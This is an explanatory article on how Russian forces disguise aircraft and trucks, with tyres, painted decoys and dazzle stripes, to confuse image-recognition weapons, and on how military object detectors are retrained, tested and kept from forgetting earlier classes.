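Russian crews built cages to stop drones, rode motorcycles for speed and hid fuel in milk trucks to fool both people and software. Two other changes seem to target recognition software. In 2023, Russian ground crews laid old tyres across the wings of parked bombers. In 2026, Russian military trucks appeared with black and white stripes, which make them easier for a person to see. Russia does not seem to have officially explained either change, so the evidence for their purpose comes from bloggers, outside experts and the timing of the changes.

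### Tyres on parked bombers

The tyres appeared in about August 2023 on Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly, some 480 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Pictures later showed them on other aircraft, including an Su-34. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were more likely there to confuse missiles that find their targets by comparing images than to serve as makeshift armour, as some observers had thought.

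Such a missile has a camera in its nose, often an infrared one. Near the end of its flight, it compares the camera's view with stored images of targets. It emits no signal while searching, and radio jamming does not affect the camera. Ukraine had recently received two nearly identical types of cruise missile that work this way, Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG. At about the time the tyres appeared, it had also begun to fire a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile, reportedly with an infrared seeker.

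Matching stored images may differ from running a trained detector, but both can fail when the target no longer resembles the reference. From above, a bomber's wings are long and smooth, and rows of tyres break up that surface with dark rings without changing the outline much. This is an appearance shift, because the tyres change how the bomber looks but not what class of object it is. They probably change its infrared image too, because thick rubber warms and cools more slowly than thin metal.

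Russian forces also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, near real ones with tyres on them. At a naval base, they painted the outline of a submarine and added a fake conning tower. The tyres would lower a weapon's recall by making it fail to detect real aircraft, and the painted outlines would lower its precision by causing false detections.

### Schuyler Moore on chasing each new disguise

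At an event in Washington in September 2024, Schuyler Moore called a plane with tyres on its wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying. She was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. Her command used such software, so her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some models. The War Zone reported it as American confirmation of what Russia was trying to do, but in that passage of the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she did not name Russia or cite a test. Her remark does not establish why Russia put tyres on its planes or whether a missile ever missed because of them.

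She was mainly talking about delay. Her command might get an updated model only twice a year, while an enemy could start covering equipment with tarpaulins or switch to other vehicles at any time. She wanted the people who noticed such a change to label the new pictures themselves and send them to retrain the model. If that took six months, she said, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. The command would then spend "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain".

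Some simple arithmetic supports her. If a new disguise appears every *T* days and an update takes *U* days, the model is out of date for *U*/*T* of the time, or all of it if *U* is as long as *T*. With a new disguise every 60 days, a six-month update never catches up. A 30-day update leaves the model out of date half the time, and a one-week update about 12% of the time. (This assumes that each disguise spreads at once and that each update works perfectly.)

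Central Command responded with a competition called Desert Sentry, for models that users could retrain with little or no programming. About 100 companies applied. The command picked five and planned to give their models to five groups of users the following month. The companies could not talk to the users during the trial, because Moore wanted to know whether someone far from any engineer could manage alone. She presented this as a hypothesis that might be wrong.

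### Zebra stripes and swirls

The first pictures of striped trucks spread online in late May 2026. They showed KAMAZ and Ural heavy trucks in at least two patterns, according to The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. One had roughly straight zebra stripes, and another had leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of each truck, including the wheels and tyres. The War Zone could not tell whether the crews had painted the trucks black first or had added white to the usual dark green.

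Reporters named the pattern after dazzle camouflage, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for the Royal Navy in 1917. Submarine crews aimed by estimating a ship's speed and heading through a periscope, using clues such as the height of the masts and the angle of the bow. Dazzle's clashing shapes made those estimates less accurate, although the ship remained easy to see.

The trucks appeared while Ukraine was stepping up its drone strikes on Russian supply roads. Khomenko reports in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had announced a programme called "Logistic Lockdown" against depots, command centres and transport corridors.

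The Hornet, a US-made attack drone with a polystyrene body, is the drone most often mentioned in connection with the paint. Ukraine has used it since spring 2026. RFE/RL gives its reported price as $6,000. Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry*, a Czech news report, puts the price below $5,000 and says the drone operates 30 to 180 kilometres behind the front. The same report says that Ukrainian operators trained the drone's semi-autonomous guidance on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, and that its Starlink satellite connection helps it resist jamming.

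Accounts differ on how much the Hornet does by itself. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" attack in which an operator selects an object, possibly one the software has flagged, and the drone flies into it, so one person could supervise several drones. Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets without a human, which does not fit Brave1's statement that a human authorises every strike. A Russian blogger wrote that the AI helps in the last phase of flight.

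Whether the paint helps depends on which account is right. If the software picks trucks out of the video, paint could keep it from flagging one. But if it only steers the drone towards a truck the operator has already selected, the truck has already been found, and strong contrast might even make it easier to track.

Decent but unofficial evidence suggests that the striped paint is meant to confuse drones. A Russian military blogger captioned one picture of a zebra-striped KAMAZ as an attempt to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly" to complicate drone targeting. None of this establishes who ordered the painting or how many trucks have it.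 The location of the striped KAMAZ in one set of photos is also unknown, according to SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era ‘Dazzle’ Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026).

### What stripes do to learned features

Most pictures of Russian army trucks show dark green paint and canvas, with few strong edges except where the cab meets the cargo body and the truck meets the road. Stripes add dozens of strong edges in places where the network's training images rarely have any.

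A small calculation shows how stripes can interfere with recognition. On a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, suppose a green truck has a brightness of 60 and the road 160. A simple edge filter, like those in a network's first layers, subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour. It gives 100 all along the side of the green truck and about zero across the smooth canvas. If the truck is painted in stripes of 30 and 230, the edges between stripes give 200, twice as much as the truck's original outline. The outline alternates between 130, where a black stripe meets the road, and −70, where a white one does. Later layers that had learned to recognise the side of a truck by its long, even edge receive a weaker and less consistent signal.

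Striped paint may lower a truck's score below the detection threshold, but it doesn't change the truck's size, shadow, movement or place on the road, so a network that relies on these may hardly be affected. Distance also reduces the effect. When each pixel covers more ground than the width of a stripe, black and white blur together and the truck appears grey in the image.

Nobody quoted on the striped trucks cited a test of them. The closest measurement comes from Stein and colleagues, who found that multispectral camouflage lowered their detector's score by roughly 11 points, far less than foliage did. Like the stripes, the camouflage changed a vehicle's surface more than its shape. This suggests that stripes would lower a detector's score moderately, though the camouflage was not designed to stand out.

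In the same experiment, training with black bars or artificial camouflage raised the detector's scores for foliage and netting but lowered its score for multispectral camouflage by about four points. This suggests that training on one disguise may not prepare a detector for another.

### Painted by hand or computed

Reports on the trucks often mention adversarial examples, images or objects designed to exploit a particular model's mistakes. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish translation of an article in The Economist, describes two physical ones. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle whose shell pattern led a computer to classify it as a rifle. Another team designed road stickers that made a Tesla's self-driving software steer into the oncoming lane.

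Both cases are more impressive than a striped truck and work differently. To compute an adversarial pattern, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the network's error. The attacker needs access to the model, or at least to a similar one.

A toy model shows how much that access helps an attacker. The detector's score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by one brightness level in whichever direction lowers the score, reducing it by 10,000. If the same-sized changes are made at random, most of them cancel out. The typical net change is then the square root of 10,000, or 100, and is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

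A painter who doesn't know how the model works can compensate by using more contrast. If each random change is 100 levels instead of one, the typical effect on the toy score is again 10,000, though still in an unpredictable direction. Real networks are not simple sums, and their confidence probably falls more often than it rises when an object looks unlike the training pictures. But the comparison helps explain why a computed pattern can be too faint for a person to notice, while a hand-painted one needs high contrast.

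A computed pattern is also harder to use on a moving truck than on a single image, because it has to work from many angles and distances, in different light and under mud. A pattern computed for one model may lose much of its effect on another, or on the same model after retraining.

No report suggests that anyone computed the patterns on the Russian trucks, which differ from truck to truck and look hand-painted. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, still sees a common principle: covering the features a model was trained to recognise with unfamiliar ones. That is reasonable, but the turtle's success is not evidence that the trucks' stripes work, because the researchers who made the turtle knew which model they had to fool.

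### Thermal cameras and human operators

Humphreys expects the stripes to work for a while. He told RFE/RL that they push the vehicles "out of distribution", so they no longer resemble the pictures the classifier learned from. Geert De Cubber, the Belgian specialist in autonomous systems, agrees that patterns missing from the training data would certainly affect a detector's performance.

Defense Express, a Ukrainian military news site, is much more doubtful. It points out that dazzle camouflage worked against optical range-finding, mainly on large ships at long distances, and that machine vision does not estimate a target's speed and heading in that way. This is true, but it does not answer Humphreys, whose argument depends only on the trucks being unfamiliar. Unfamiliar paint could lower a detector's score even if dazzle had never protected ships.

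Its point about thermal cameras is stronger. These cameras measure the heat a surface gives off, and ordinary black and white paints give off about the same amount at the same temperature. The stripes should therefore be nearly invisible to them at night or under cloud. In strong sunlight, black paint absorbs more energy than white and gets hotter, so the pattern might show up faintly. The War Zone says infrared sensors may have no trouble with the paint, especially at longer wavelengths. Infrared light at the shortest wavelengths is mostly reflected sunlight, so a camera that uses it works more like an ordinary one.

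Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the paint would offer very little protection if the thermal camera did most of the detecting. Nick Reynolds of RUSI added that the paint's effect also depends on how the drone combines the two, and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature. Neither they nor Defense Express say which camera feeds the Hornet's recognition software.

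Defense Express also argues that human operators still make most attack decisions, and that stripes on a KAMAZ would have little effect on them, perhaps only a psychological one. Humphreys agrees that a person can easily see through the disguise. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that every drone still needed at least one human operator in July.

How much this helps depends on how closely the operator watches. In the invented example below, a detector flags 85% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones. The operator also notices some trucks without an alert, independently of the detector. If the detector finds a share *d* of the trucks and the operator finds a share *h*, together they find 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*).

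| What the operator is doing | Trucks noticed without an alert | Plain trucks found | Striped trucks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching one drone's video closely | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Supervising several drones | 20% | 88% | 52% |
| Not watching the search | 0% | 85% | 40% |

The paint hardly matters when each drone has its own attentive operator, but it matters much more when one person depends on alerts from several drones, as RFE/RL suggests the Hornet might allow. The table also slightly underrates the operators, who would probably notice a striped truck more often than a green one. The War Zone similarly says that such paint is worth having only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck themselves, even through a camera.

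### Retraining and the next pattern

Even Humphreys expects any one paint pattern to work only briefly. He told RFE/RL that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of vehicles with dazzle paint, and that Russian crews could then change the pattern and restart the cycle.

A drone that films one truck for a minute at 25 frames a second produces 1,500 images, so a few minutes of footage can yield thousands. But frames of the same truck are nearly identical, so a network trained on them mostly learns to recognise that one truck on that road. Footage of different striped trucks, in different light and from different angles, stays scarce as long as few trucks have stripes.

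This limits what Russia can gain. If ten trucks have stripes and the paint lowers recall by 40 percentage points, an average of four more trucks escape detection each time drones search for all ten. If 5,000 trucks have stripes, the potential gain is much larger, but Ukrainian drones will soon have filmed enough of them to retrain the model. The Economist makes the same point about common patterns and concludes that any one pattern will probably help only temporarily. Crews could paint every truck differently, but a network trained on many patterns might learn to ignore paint and rely on shape. The War Zone considers it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns.

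RFE/RL suggested that the swirling pattern might mean the cycle had already begun. That seems premature, because The War Zone described both the stripes and the swirls in one article a few days after the first pictures, which left little time for Ukraine to retrain a model and for Russia to respond. Two workshops painting trucks differently would explain the two patterns just as well.

Retraining can also cause new mistakes. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag anything similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Pedestrian crossings might cause the same problem. In an invented example, a drone's cameras pass over 20 striped trucks and 2,000 harmless objects with bold black and white patterns. The retrained model finds 18 of the trucks and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects, which gives 20 false alarms and a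 precision of 47%. Developers can reduce false alarms by adding pictures of crossings and logos to the training data without drawing boxes around them, so that the model learns not to identify a truck by its stripes alone.

Marijan sees a risk here, but The War Zone suggests that a drone could learn to look for the pattern and treat any vehicle that has it as hostile, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks. This would remove much of the doubt about which vehicles are military on a road shared with civilians, because a building firm might own a Ural in white civilian paint but almost certainly not a zebra-striped one.

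Which of them is right depends largely on how distinctive the stripes remain in drone video. A striped truck is unmistakable in a sharp picture, but in a blurred one it may not differ enough from a truck with a large logo. The stripes would also stop being useful for recognition if civilian drivers began painting them on their own trucks for protection.

### Ships, orange trucks and strike footage

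The paint spread after the first pictures, though nobody has published a count. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, reported in June that people in occupied territory were increasingly noticing trucks and other vehicles with black and white patterns. According to the Economist article, some Russian drones also had dazzle patterns by July, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify.

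By August, a photograph had appeared showing the Russian cargo ship Mechta S in Istanbul's Haydarpaşa port, covered in geometric shapes. UNIAN interpreted the paint as another attempt to confuse AI-guided drones and quoted Russian complaints that it would probably work about as well as the earlier ones. If the paint was meant for drones, this type of camouflage has spread beyond military vehicles.

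That same month, Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to the mayor of Mariupol, reported that Russian forces were painting military trucks orange instead of the usual blue. He did not know whether this was an autumn trend, an attempt to confuse AI or a shortage of blue paint. The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA noted that both colours are typical of roadworks vehicles, tankers and municipal trucks, and suggested that the army was trying to blend in with civilian traffic. It also argued that bright colours disrupt recognition software trained on military green. These are different problems, because a detector trained on ordinary traffic should find an orange truck easily, and the difficulty is then knowing whose it is.

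Strike footage has not settled whether the stripes work. A Ukrainian special forces regiment released video of Hornets catching up with heavy trucks on the R-280 highway and hitting them one after another, but UA.News' *Ukrainian Hornet drones attack Russian trucks on the route to Crimea* mentions no unusual paint. Censor.NET's *Ruscists tried to escape Ukrainian "Hornet" kamikaze drone* credits an operator with hitting a Russian vehicle that had turned its side to the drone, which fits the view that people still play a large part in Hornet attacks.

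Even a clear video of a Hornet destroying a striped truck would prove little, because it would not show how many other striped trucks the software had missed. A fair test would compare how often drones found striped and plain trucks on the same roads, but Ukrainian units publish their hits and not the vehicles their drones flew past.

The paint has not made the roads near the front safe for trucks. On 1 August, a Russian drone technician told the state news agency TASS that trucks were bringing ammunition no closer than 40 kilometres to the front. Buggies and Bukhanka vans took it the next 20 kilometres, and soldiers carried it the rest of the way on foot or by quad bike.

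## How a detector is updated for a new kind of vehicle

Cages, shells, motorcycles and striped paint cause different problems, but developers update a detector for each in much the same way. Someone notices that the detector is missing a vehicle, and people collect and label pictures of it. Developers then train the model further on those pictures, which is usually the quick part. The new version has to pass a test and reach the people and drones that use it.

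### Where the time goes

Suppose that a detector keeps missing turtle tanks, and its developers want to fix this.

| Step | What it involves | Mainly takes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Realising that the detector misses these tanks | Human time |
| Collecting | Finding frames of turtle tanks, and of sheds that resemble them | Human time |
| Labelling | Agreeing on a class and drawing boxes | Human time |
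| Relabelling | Finding turtle tanks that annotators overlooked in old footage | Human time |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model on new and old pictures together | Computing time |
| Testing | Choosing separate footage, scoring the model and studying its errors | Both |
| Distributing | Approving the new version and installing it | Human time |

Labeling can take much longer than training, as an example with invented numbers shows. Drawing boxes on 600 new frames at 30 seconds each takes five hours, and rechecking 10,000 old pictures at three seconds each takes a little over eight. If a graphics card processes 200 pictures a second during training, 50 passes through all 10,600 take about 44 minutes. A faster card would therefore save less than an hour out of about 14, and that total doesn't include the time spent finding the frames.

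*Method of Dataset Filling and Recognition of Moving Objects in Video Sequences* (Nazarkevych, Lytvyn and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Lviv Polytechnic manually collected more than a thousand pictures of tanks from electronic books and websites and labelled them to train YOLOv8. The model still performed poorly in snow, and at night without a thermal camera, so improving it would probably have meant collecting and labelling more pictures.

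Institutions can slow an update further. Shelby Pierson is a former analysis director at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), she writes that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the pictures they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt, and that approval processes then freeze each model. She is describing American agencies, and Ukrainian developers may face fewer such obstacles.

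### Misses that raise no alert

Missed vehicles are harder to notice than false alarms. A person can see when the detector has drawn a box around a bush, but it draws no box around a missed vehicle, just as it draws none over an empty field.

*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026), a study of landmine detection, shows how misleading this can be. The researchers trained 35 detectors on footage from Italy to find two types of dummy landmine lying on the ground, then tested them on other Italian footage and on footage from the United States. On the American footage, the precision of one detector, D-FINE-XLarge, rose from 0.91 to 0.98, while its recall fell from 0.76 to 0.36. Someone who saw only its reports would have thought it had improved, although it was missing almost two thirds of the mines. This was an extreme case, but many of the other detectors also lost more recall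 than precision.

The most direct way to discover that a detector has missed a vehicle is for a person to notice that the vehicle has no box around it and report it. This works best when people watch the video anyway, as FPV pilots do, and worst on streams that the software ranks as inactive, because few people watch them.

Developers can also have a person review detections that scored just below the threshold, which would catch some caged tanks but also flag many bushes by mistake. This method misses vehicles that the network scores near zero, as it might a turtle tank that resembles a shed. It also misses vehicles that the network confidently mislabels, such as a turtle tank reported as a truck with a score of 0.9, because their scores are too high to trigger a review.

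An out-of-distribution test checks whether an input differs from the training data. A common version compares the patterns a network extracts from a new picture with those it extracted from the training pictures, and flags the new picture if they are far apart. Lekhak and colleagues made a similar comparison of 3,000 Italian and 3,000 American pictures, which fell into largely separate groups. Such a test would probably have flagged the American footage, but it could not have predicted how much each detector's performance would fall. One detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell only from 0.88 to 0.80, while another's fell from 0.79 to 0.19.

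Such a test has other weaknesses on drone video. A turtle tank that covers 75 × 40 pixels fills less than 0.04% of a 3,840 × 2,160-pixel frame, so a score for the whole frame mostly reflects the scenery. The first snow of winter may trigger the test everywhere. Scoring each box separately avoids this problem but misses any object the detector hasn't boxed. The test is also unlikely to flag a milk truck full of diesel, because the truck looks ordinary.

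Another method, called Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same picture through the network several times, switching off a random part of the network each time. If the answers vary widely, the system marks the prediction as unreliable. Lekhak and colleagues describe an earlier study that used this method to flag doubtful identifications of munitions. The system in that study identified the object in each simulated picture without having to locate it, so it remains unclear how well the method works in the field.

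Having a person watch randomly chosen clips, including those in which the detector found nothing, avoids most of these blind spots. But if one clip in 1,000 shows a turtle tank, the reviewer has to watch about 3,000 clips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At ten seconds each, that takes more than eight hours.

### New labels and old mistakes

Once developers know about the problem, they need varied examples. Twenty frames of different turtle tanks are usually more useful than 1,000 frames of one. They also need pictures of similar-looking things, such as sheds and barns, with no boxes drawn around them. Pierson writes that these negative examples often matter as much as pictures of the target. The annotators must then decide whether to label a turtle tank "tank" or give it its own class, and apply that choice to every picture, including the old ones, because any turtle tank without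 a box in last year's footage would still teach the network to ignore turtle tanks.

Lekhak and colleagues measured how much such errors can matter. They inspected all 33,771 of their landmine pictures, which came from a public dataset, and found many mistakes. In some videos, the boxes appeared several frames after a mine came into view or stayed after it left. Other boxes were too large or in the wrong place. The team relabelled every picture by hand, and three reviewers voted on each change. The number of training pictures marked as empty fell by 1,038.

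They then trained five sizes of YOLOv8 on the same pictures with the old labels and with the corrected ones, and scored each model against both sets. The table gives the average mAP on Italian test footage, out of 100.

| Labels used in training | Graded with old labels | Graded with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 69.4 | 60.4 |
| Corrected | 43.0 | 87.5 |

Correcting the training labels raised the score by 27 points, without any new pictures, when the model was tested against corrected labels. A developer who corrected only the training labels would have seen the score drop from 69.4 to 43.0, because many correct detections counted as errors under the old test labels. The developer might then have discarded the better model.

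A simpler mistake affected the American footage. Detectors store classes as numbers, and the original labels had the numbers of the two mine types swapped. Models trained on the old labels averaged 10.1, but the same predictions scored 35.0 when the researchers swapped the numbers back. Before the correction, a reader would have blamed most of the low score on the change of country. A developer could make the same mistake by inserting "motorcycle" into the middle of a numbered class list, or by merging two datasets that number their classes differently.

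Merging datasets can provide more pictures when they are scarce, but the labels may not match. In *Recognition of military equipment using computer vision methods*, Antoshchuk (2025) built two YOLOv8 models from open datasets at Kyiv-Mohyla Academy and had to deal with mismatched labels. The models scored 69.5% and 72.4% mAP.

### A few real pictures and many artificial ones

When a vehicle has just appeared, developers may have only a few pictures of it, but they can make more. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add camouflage to real photographs. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, generated whole pictures.

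A diffusion model produces a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a written description. The team used FLUX, a general-purpose model that had been trained on few pictures of military vehicles and did not reliably draw a particular type. So they trained a small add-on for each of 15 vehicle types, including the T-90 tank and the BTR-80 troop carrier, and left FLUX's weights unchanged. Each add-on was trained on only eight or 24 real photographs. The team then generated 150 pictures of each type and trained a detector on real and generated pictures together.

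They compared this with an older technique, in which software renders a 3D model of the vehicle against a photographed background. They also tried combining the two methods, using outlines from the 3D models to set the shape and viewpoint of the pictures that FLUX generated. The table gives mAP on 449 real test photographs, averaged over three training runs.

| Training pictures | 8 real photos per type | 24 real photos per type |
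|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and FLUX | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and FLUX with outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, 3D renderings and FLUX with outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

FLUX alone added eight points with eight real photographs of each type, and about three with 24. The 3D renderings helped more in both cases. The best mixture with eight real photographs scored 82.7, almost the same as 24 real photographs alone. So finding another 16 good photographs of a new vehicle may help as much as the whole artificial pipeline. Artificial pictures also worked poorly as a replacement for real ones. A detector trained only on the 3D renderings scored 26.6.

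Viewpoint is the main limitation for drone video. The test photographs came from the internet and mostly show vehicles close up. FLUX tended to draw vehicles from the front or slightly to one side, even when the description asked for something else. Fokkinga and colleagues think this bias may have suited their test pictures, but it would be less useful for a camera 200 metres above a field. Outlines from a 3D model can control the viewpoint, but someone has to build the model. One T-90 model can be reused for thousands of T-90s, whereas every turtle tank is different.

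A developer can also take a network already trained on everyday photographs, freeze its early layers so that their weights stay fixed, and train only the last layers on the military pictures. Adjusting far fewer weights makes the network less likely to memorise a small dataset.

*Recognizing Military Equipment From Satellite Images Using AI* (Vytrykush and Huzynets, 2025), from Lviv Polytechnic, describes training networks to sort pictures into three classes: T-72 tanks, BMP fighting vehicles and everything else. The 4,022 pictures came from Flickr, YouTube and other websites, not from satellites as the title suggests, and the networks classified whole pictures without drawing boxes around vehicles. ResNet50, an existing network, averaged 95.2% accuracy after its final layers were replaced and only the new ones were trained. A small network trained from scratch, with extra pictures made by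 shifting, rotating and enlarging the originals, averaged 79.1%.

On 30 pictures from other sources, the frozen network averaged 87.7% and the small one 44.0%. This is good evidence for starting with a pretrained network, but it does not show how much the artificial pictures helped, because the two networks also differed in size and design. Vytrykush and Huzynets recommend expanding the dataset in their abstract, but report in their conclusions that further training with new sets of pictures did not affect accuracy. They also propose placing 3D models on backgrounds from Google Maps, but report no measurements of whether this helps.

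The results may also be older than the article. It refers to a public dataset from the Digital Geography Lab, and at one point the text describes the article as presenting a system for social media images. That description closely matches the title of a 2017 paper by Tuomo Hiippala, which the article cites.

### Forgetting and replay

If the developers fine-tune the detector only on pictures of turtle tanks, the loss function will not count errors on ordinary tanks. The detector uses the same weights to recognize both, so training it on turtle tanks can ruin its ability to recognize ordinary ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

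A model with a single weight, *w*, shows the mechanism. Suppose that its error on old pictures is (*w* − 1)² and on new ones (*w* − 3)². It has learned the old pictures perfectly, so *w* = 1. Further training on new pictures alone moves *w* to 3, and the error on the old ones rises from 0 to 4. If a share *r* of the training pictures are old, the model minimises

*r*(*w* − 1)² + (1 − *r*)(*w* − 3)²

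which gives *w* = 3 − 2*r*. With *r* = 0.25, *w* settles at 2.5, and the error on old pictures is 2.25 instead of 4. The price is an error of 0.25 on the new ones. A real network has millions of weights and can often do well on both, so the compromise is usually less painful.

Mixing old pictures into the new training set in this way is called replay. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) counts it among the most effective remedies for forgetting. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned five groups of ten objects, one group after another. Plain fine-tuning produced a forgetting score of 85.3%. Two methods that limit changes to the model instead of using replay reduced this to 72.1% and 76.8%. Forgetting was lower but still high, at 54.2% and 48.6%, with two methods that kept a full store of old examples.

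Nae, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning on the Fly*, got better results with a small YOLO model. They taught YOLOv11-nano five classes one at a time: three types of ground vehicle, then drones, then people. At each stage they replayed some of the earlier pictures, chosen either at random or by testing the current model on old pictures and picking those on which its recall had fallen most.

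The table shows the average final mAP over all five classes, using a strict version of the measure that rewards tight boxes. The "change" columns show how many points a class's score changed, on average, from just after the model learned it to the end.

| Replay budget | Random pictures: final score | Random pictures: change | Most-forgotten pictures: final score | Most-forgotten pictures: change |
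|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.2 | −11.7 | 83.0 | −5.3 |
| 10% | 75.1 | −3.4 | 86.5 | −1.4 |
| 25% | 85.1 | +2.8 | 87.9 | +3.2 |
| 50% | 88.7 | +3.7 | 87.9 | +3.6 |

With a replay budget of 25% or more, later training slightly improved results on the earlier classes, and how the pictures were chosen hardly mattered. With 5%, choosing pictures carefully rather than at random added almost 22 points to the final score, though the exact gap is uncertain because the results for random pictures varied a great deal across the three training runs. Nae and colleagues report that a model without replay did substantially worse.

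Their pictures showed five classes under controlled, mostly indoor conditions, which are very different from those on a battlefield. They also added new classes, whereas a caged tank is an old class with a new appearance. Forgetting may be milder with caged tanks, because the old and new pictures share a label and some visible parts.

*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* cites a finding that in two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, forgetting occurs mainly in the part that names the object, not the part that adjusts the box. After a careless update, such a detector might still draw a good box around an ordinary tank but label it as something else. A developer who checks only whether boxes appear could miss the error.

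Replay requires access to the old pictures, which secrecy rules may prevent. *YOLO-IOD* (2025) lists the alternatives: protecting the weights that mattered most for earlier classes, giving each task its own part of the network, or distillation, which trains the new model to match the old model's outputs as well as the new labels. The old model treats turtle tanks as background, though, so developers have to exclude those parts of the picture from distillation or the new model will copy the mistake.

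### Detectors that take instructions in words

Some newer detectors have no fixed class list. They are trained on images paired with text, so a user can type "motorcycle" and the model draws a box around whatever matches best. In principle, this could remove the need to retrain when a new kind of vehicle appears.

So far, the better-supported use of text-prompted detectors is labelling pictures. Nae and colleagues gave one such detector short prompts, including "flying vehicle" for a drone, and used it to draw boxes on 14,400 video frames. People then checked every frame and edited only about 200. At two seconds a frame, that check would take eight hours, while drawing the boxes by hand at 30 seconds a frame would take 120. The team then trained a small YOLO model on these labels.

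Fokkinga and colleagues did something similar with their artificial pictures, prompting a model called Grounding DINO with "military vehicle" and keeping its best box in each picture. The boxes looked accurate, but the task was much easier than finding a 28-pixel motorcycle in a treeline. Each picture needed only one box, and the model did not have to tell a T-90 from a Leopard because the researchers already knew which vehicle they had asked FLUX to draw.

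Training on text does not by itself protect a detector from unfamiliar conditions. Lekhak and colleagues fine-tuned YOLO-World, which accepts text prompts, on their two mine types, as they did the other models. The largest version's mAP fell from 0.89 on Italian footage to 0.51 on American footage. YOLO11-Large, which does not use text, fell from 0.91 to 0.53. The researchers did not test YOLO-World with prompts alone, so its performance without fine-tuning is unknown.

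Other models learn a class from a few pictures. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes teaching a model that handles both pictures and text the 80 everyday classes of the COCO dataset, with at most five training pictures per class. The model learned the classes in groups of eight or 16, and distillation from its previous version helped it keep its ability to locate objects. This method still requires training, but it needs far less labelling.

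That model, Qwen2-VL-7B, is almost certainly too large for the computer on an FPV drone, though a server that receives video from many drones might run it. It has roughly seven billion weights, compared with 2.6 million in the smallest version of YOLO11. A sensible compromise is to use the large model to label pictures of the new vehicle and then train the small model on those labeled pictures, as Nae and colleagues did.

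Nobody seems to have published a test of a text prompt on turtle tanks. "Tank covered in sheet metal" might work, or the model might label barns as tanks. Prompts also can't identify civilian cars in military use, because a vehicle's contents aren't visible in the image.

### Test frames that the model has almost seen

After training, the developers test the new version on pictures they kept out of training. When the pictures come from video, the obvious way of choosing the test pictures gives a misleading result.

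Suppose a team has a one-minute video of a turtle tank, or 1,500 frames, and randomly puts 80% of the frames in the training set and 20% in the test set. A tank moving at 10 km/h travels 11 centimetres between neighbouring frames, which are a twenty-fifth of a second apart. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 96% of test frames have an almost identical picture in the training set. Because of this overlap, which researchers call test leakage, the model can score well by memorising that tank on that road, and the score is little evidence of how well it will detect the next one.

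Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier drone study of butterfly mines in which accuracy was 99.3% on a partly withheld test set and 71.5% on a completely withheld one. The completely withheld pictures may also have been harder, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. Antoshchuk found that duplicate pictures in the merged military datasets inflated his models' confidence scores.

The Lviv Polytechnic article may have the same problem. Almost half of its pictures were video frames, taken one second apart. Vytrykush and Huzynets warn that frames from one video can share many features besides the vehicle, yet they describe shuffling all the pictures before dividing them. That would put frames from the same video in both the training and test sets. The frozen network's accuracy was 95.2% on that test set and 87.7% on the 30 outside pictures, though each outside picture changes the accuracy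 by more than three percentage points.

Dividing the data by video, or better still by vehicle and place, keeps the same turtle tank from appearing in both the training and test sets. The test then measures how well the detector finds tanks it was not trained on, but the division often reveals how little data there is. If the test footage contains 12 turtle tanks and the detector finds nine, recall is 0.75 with a standard error of about 0.13. Counting 1,500 frames of those 12 tanks as separate examples would shrink the apparent error to about 0.01, even though the extra frames add no new tanks. Keeping tanks for the test also leaves fewer for training.

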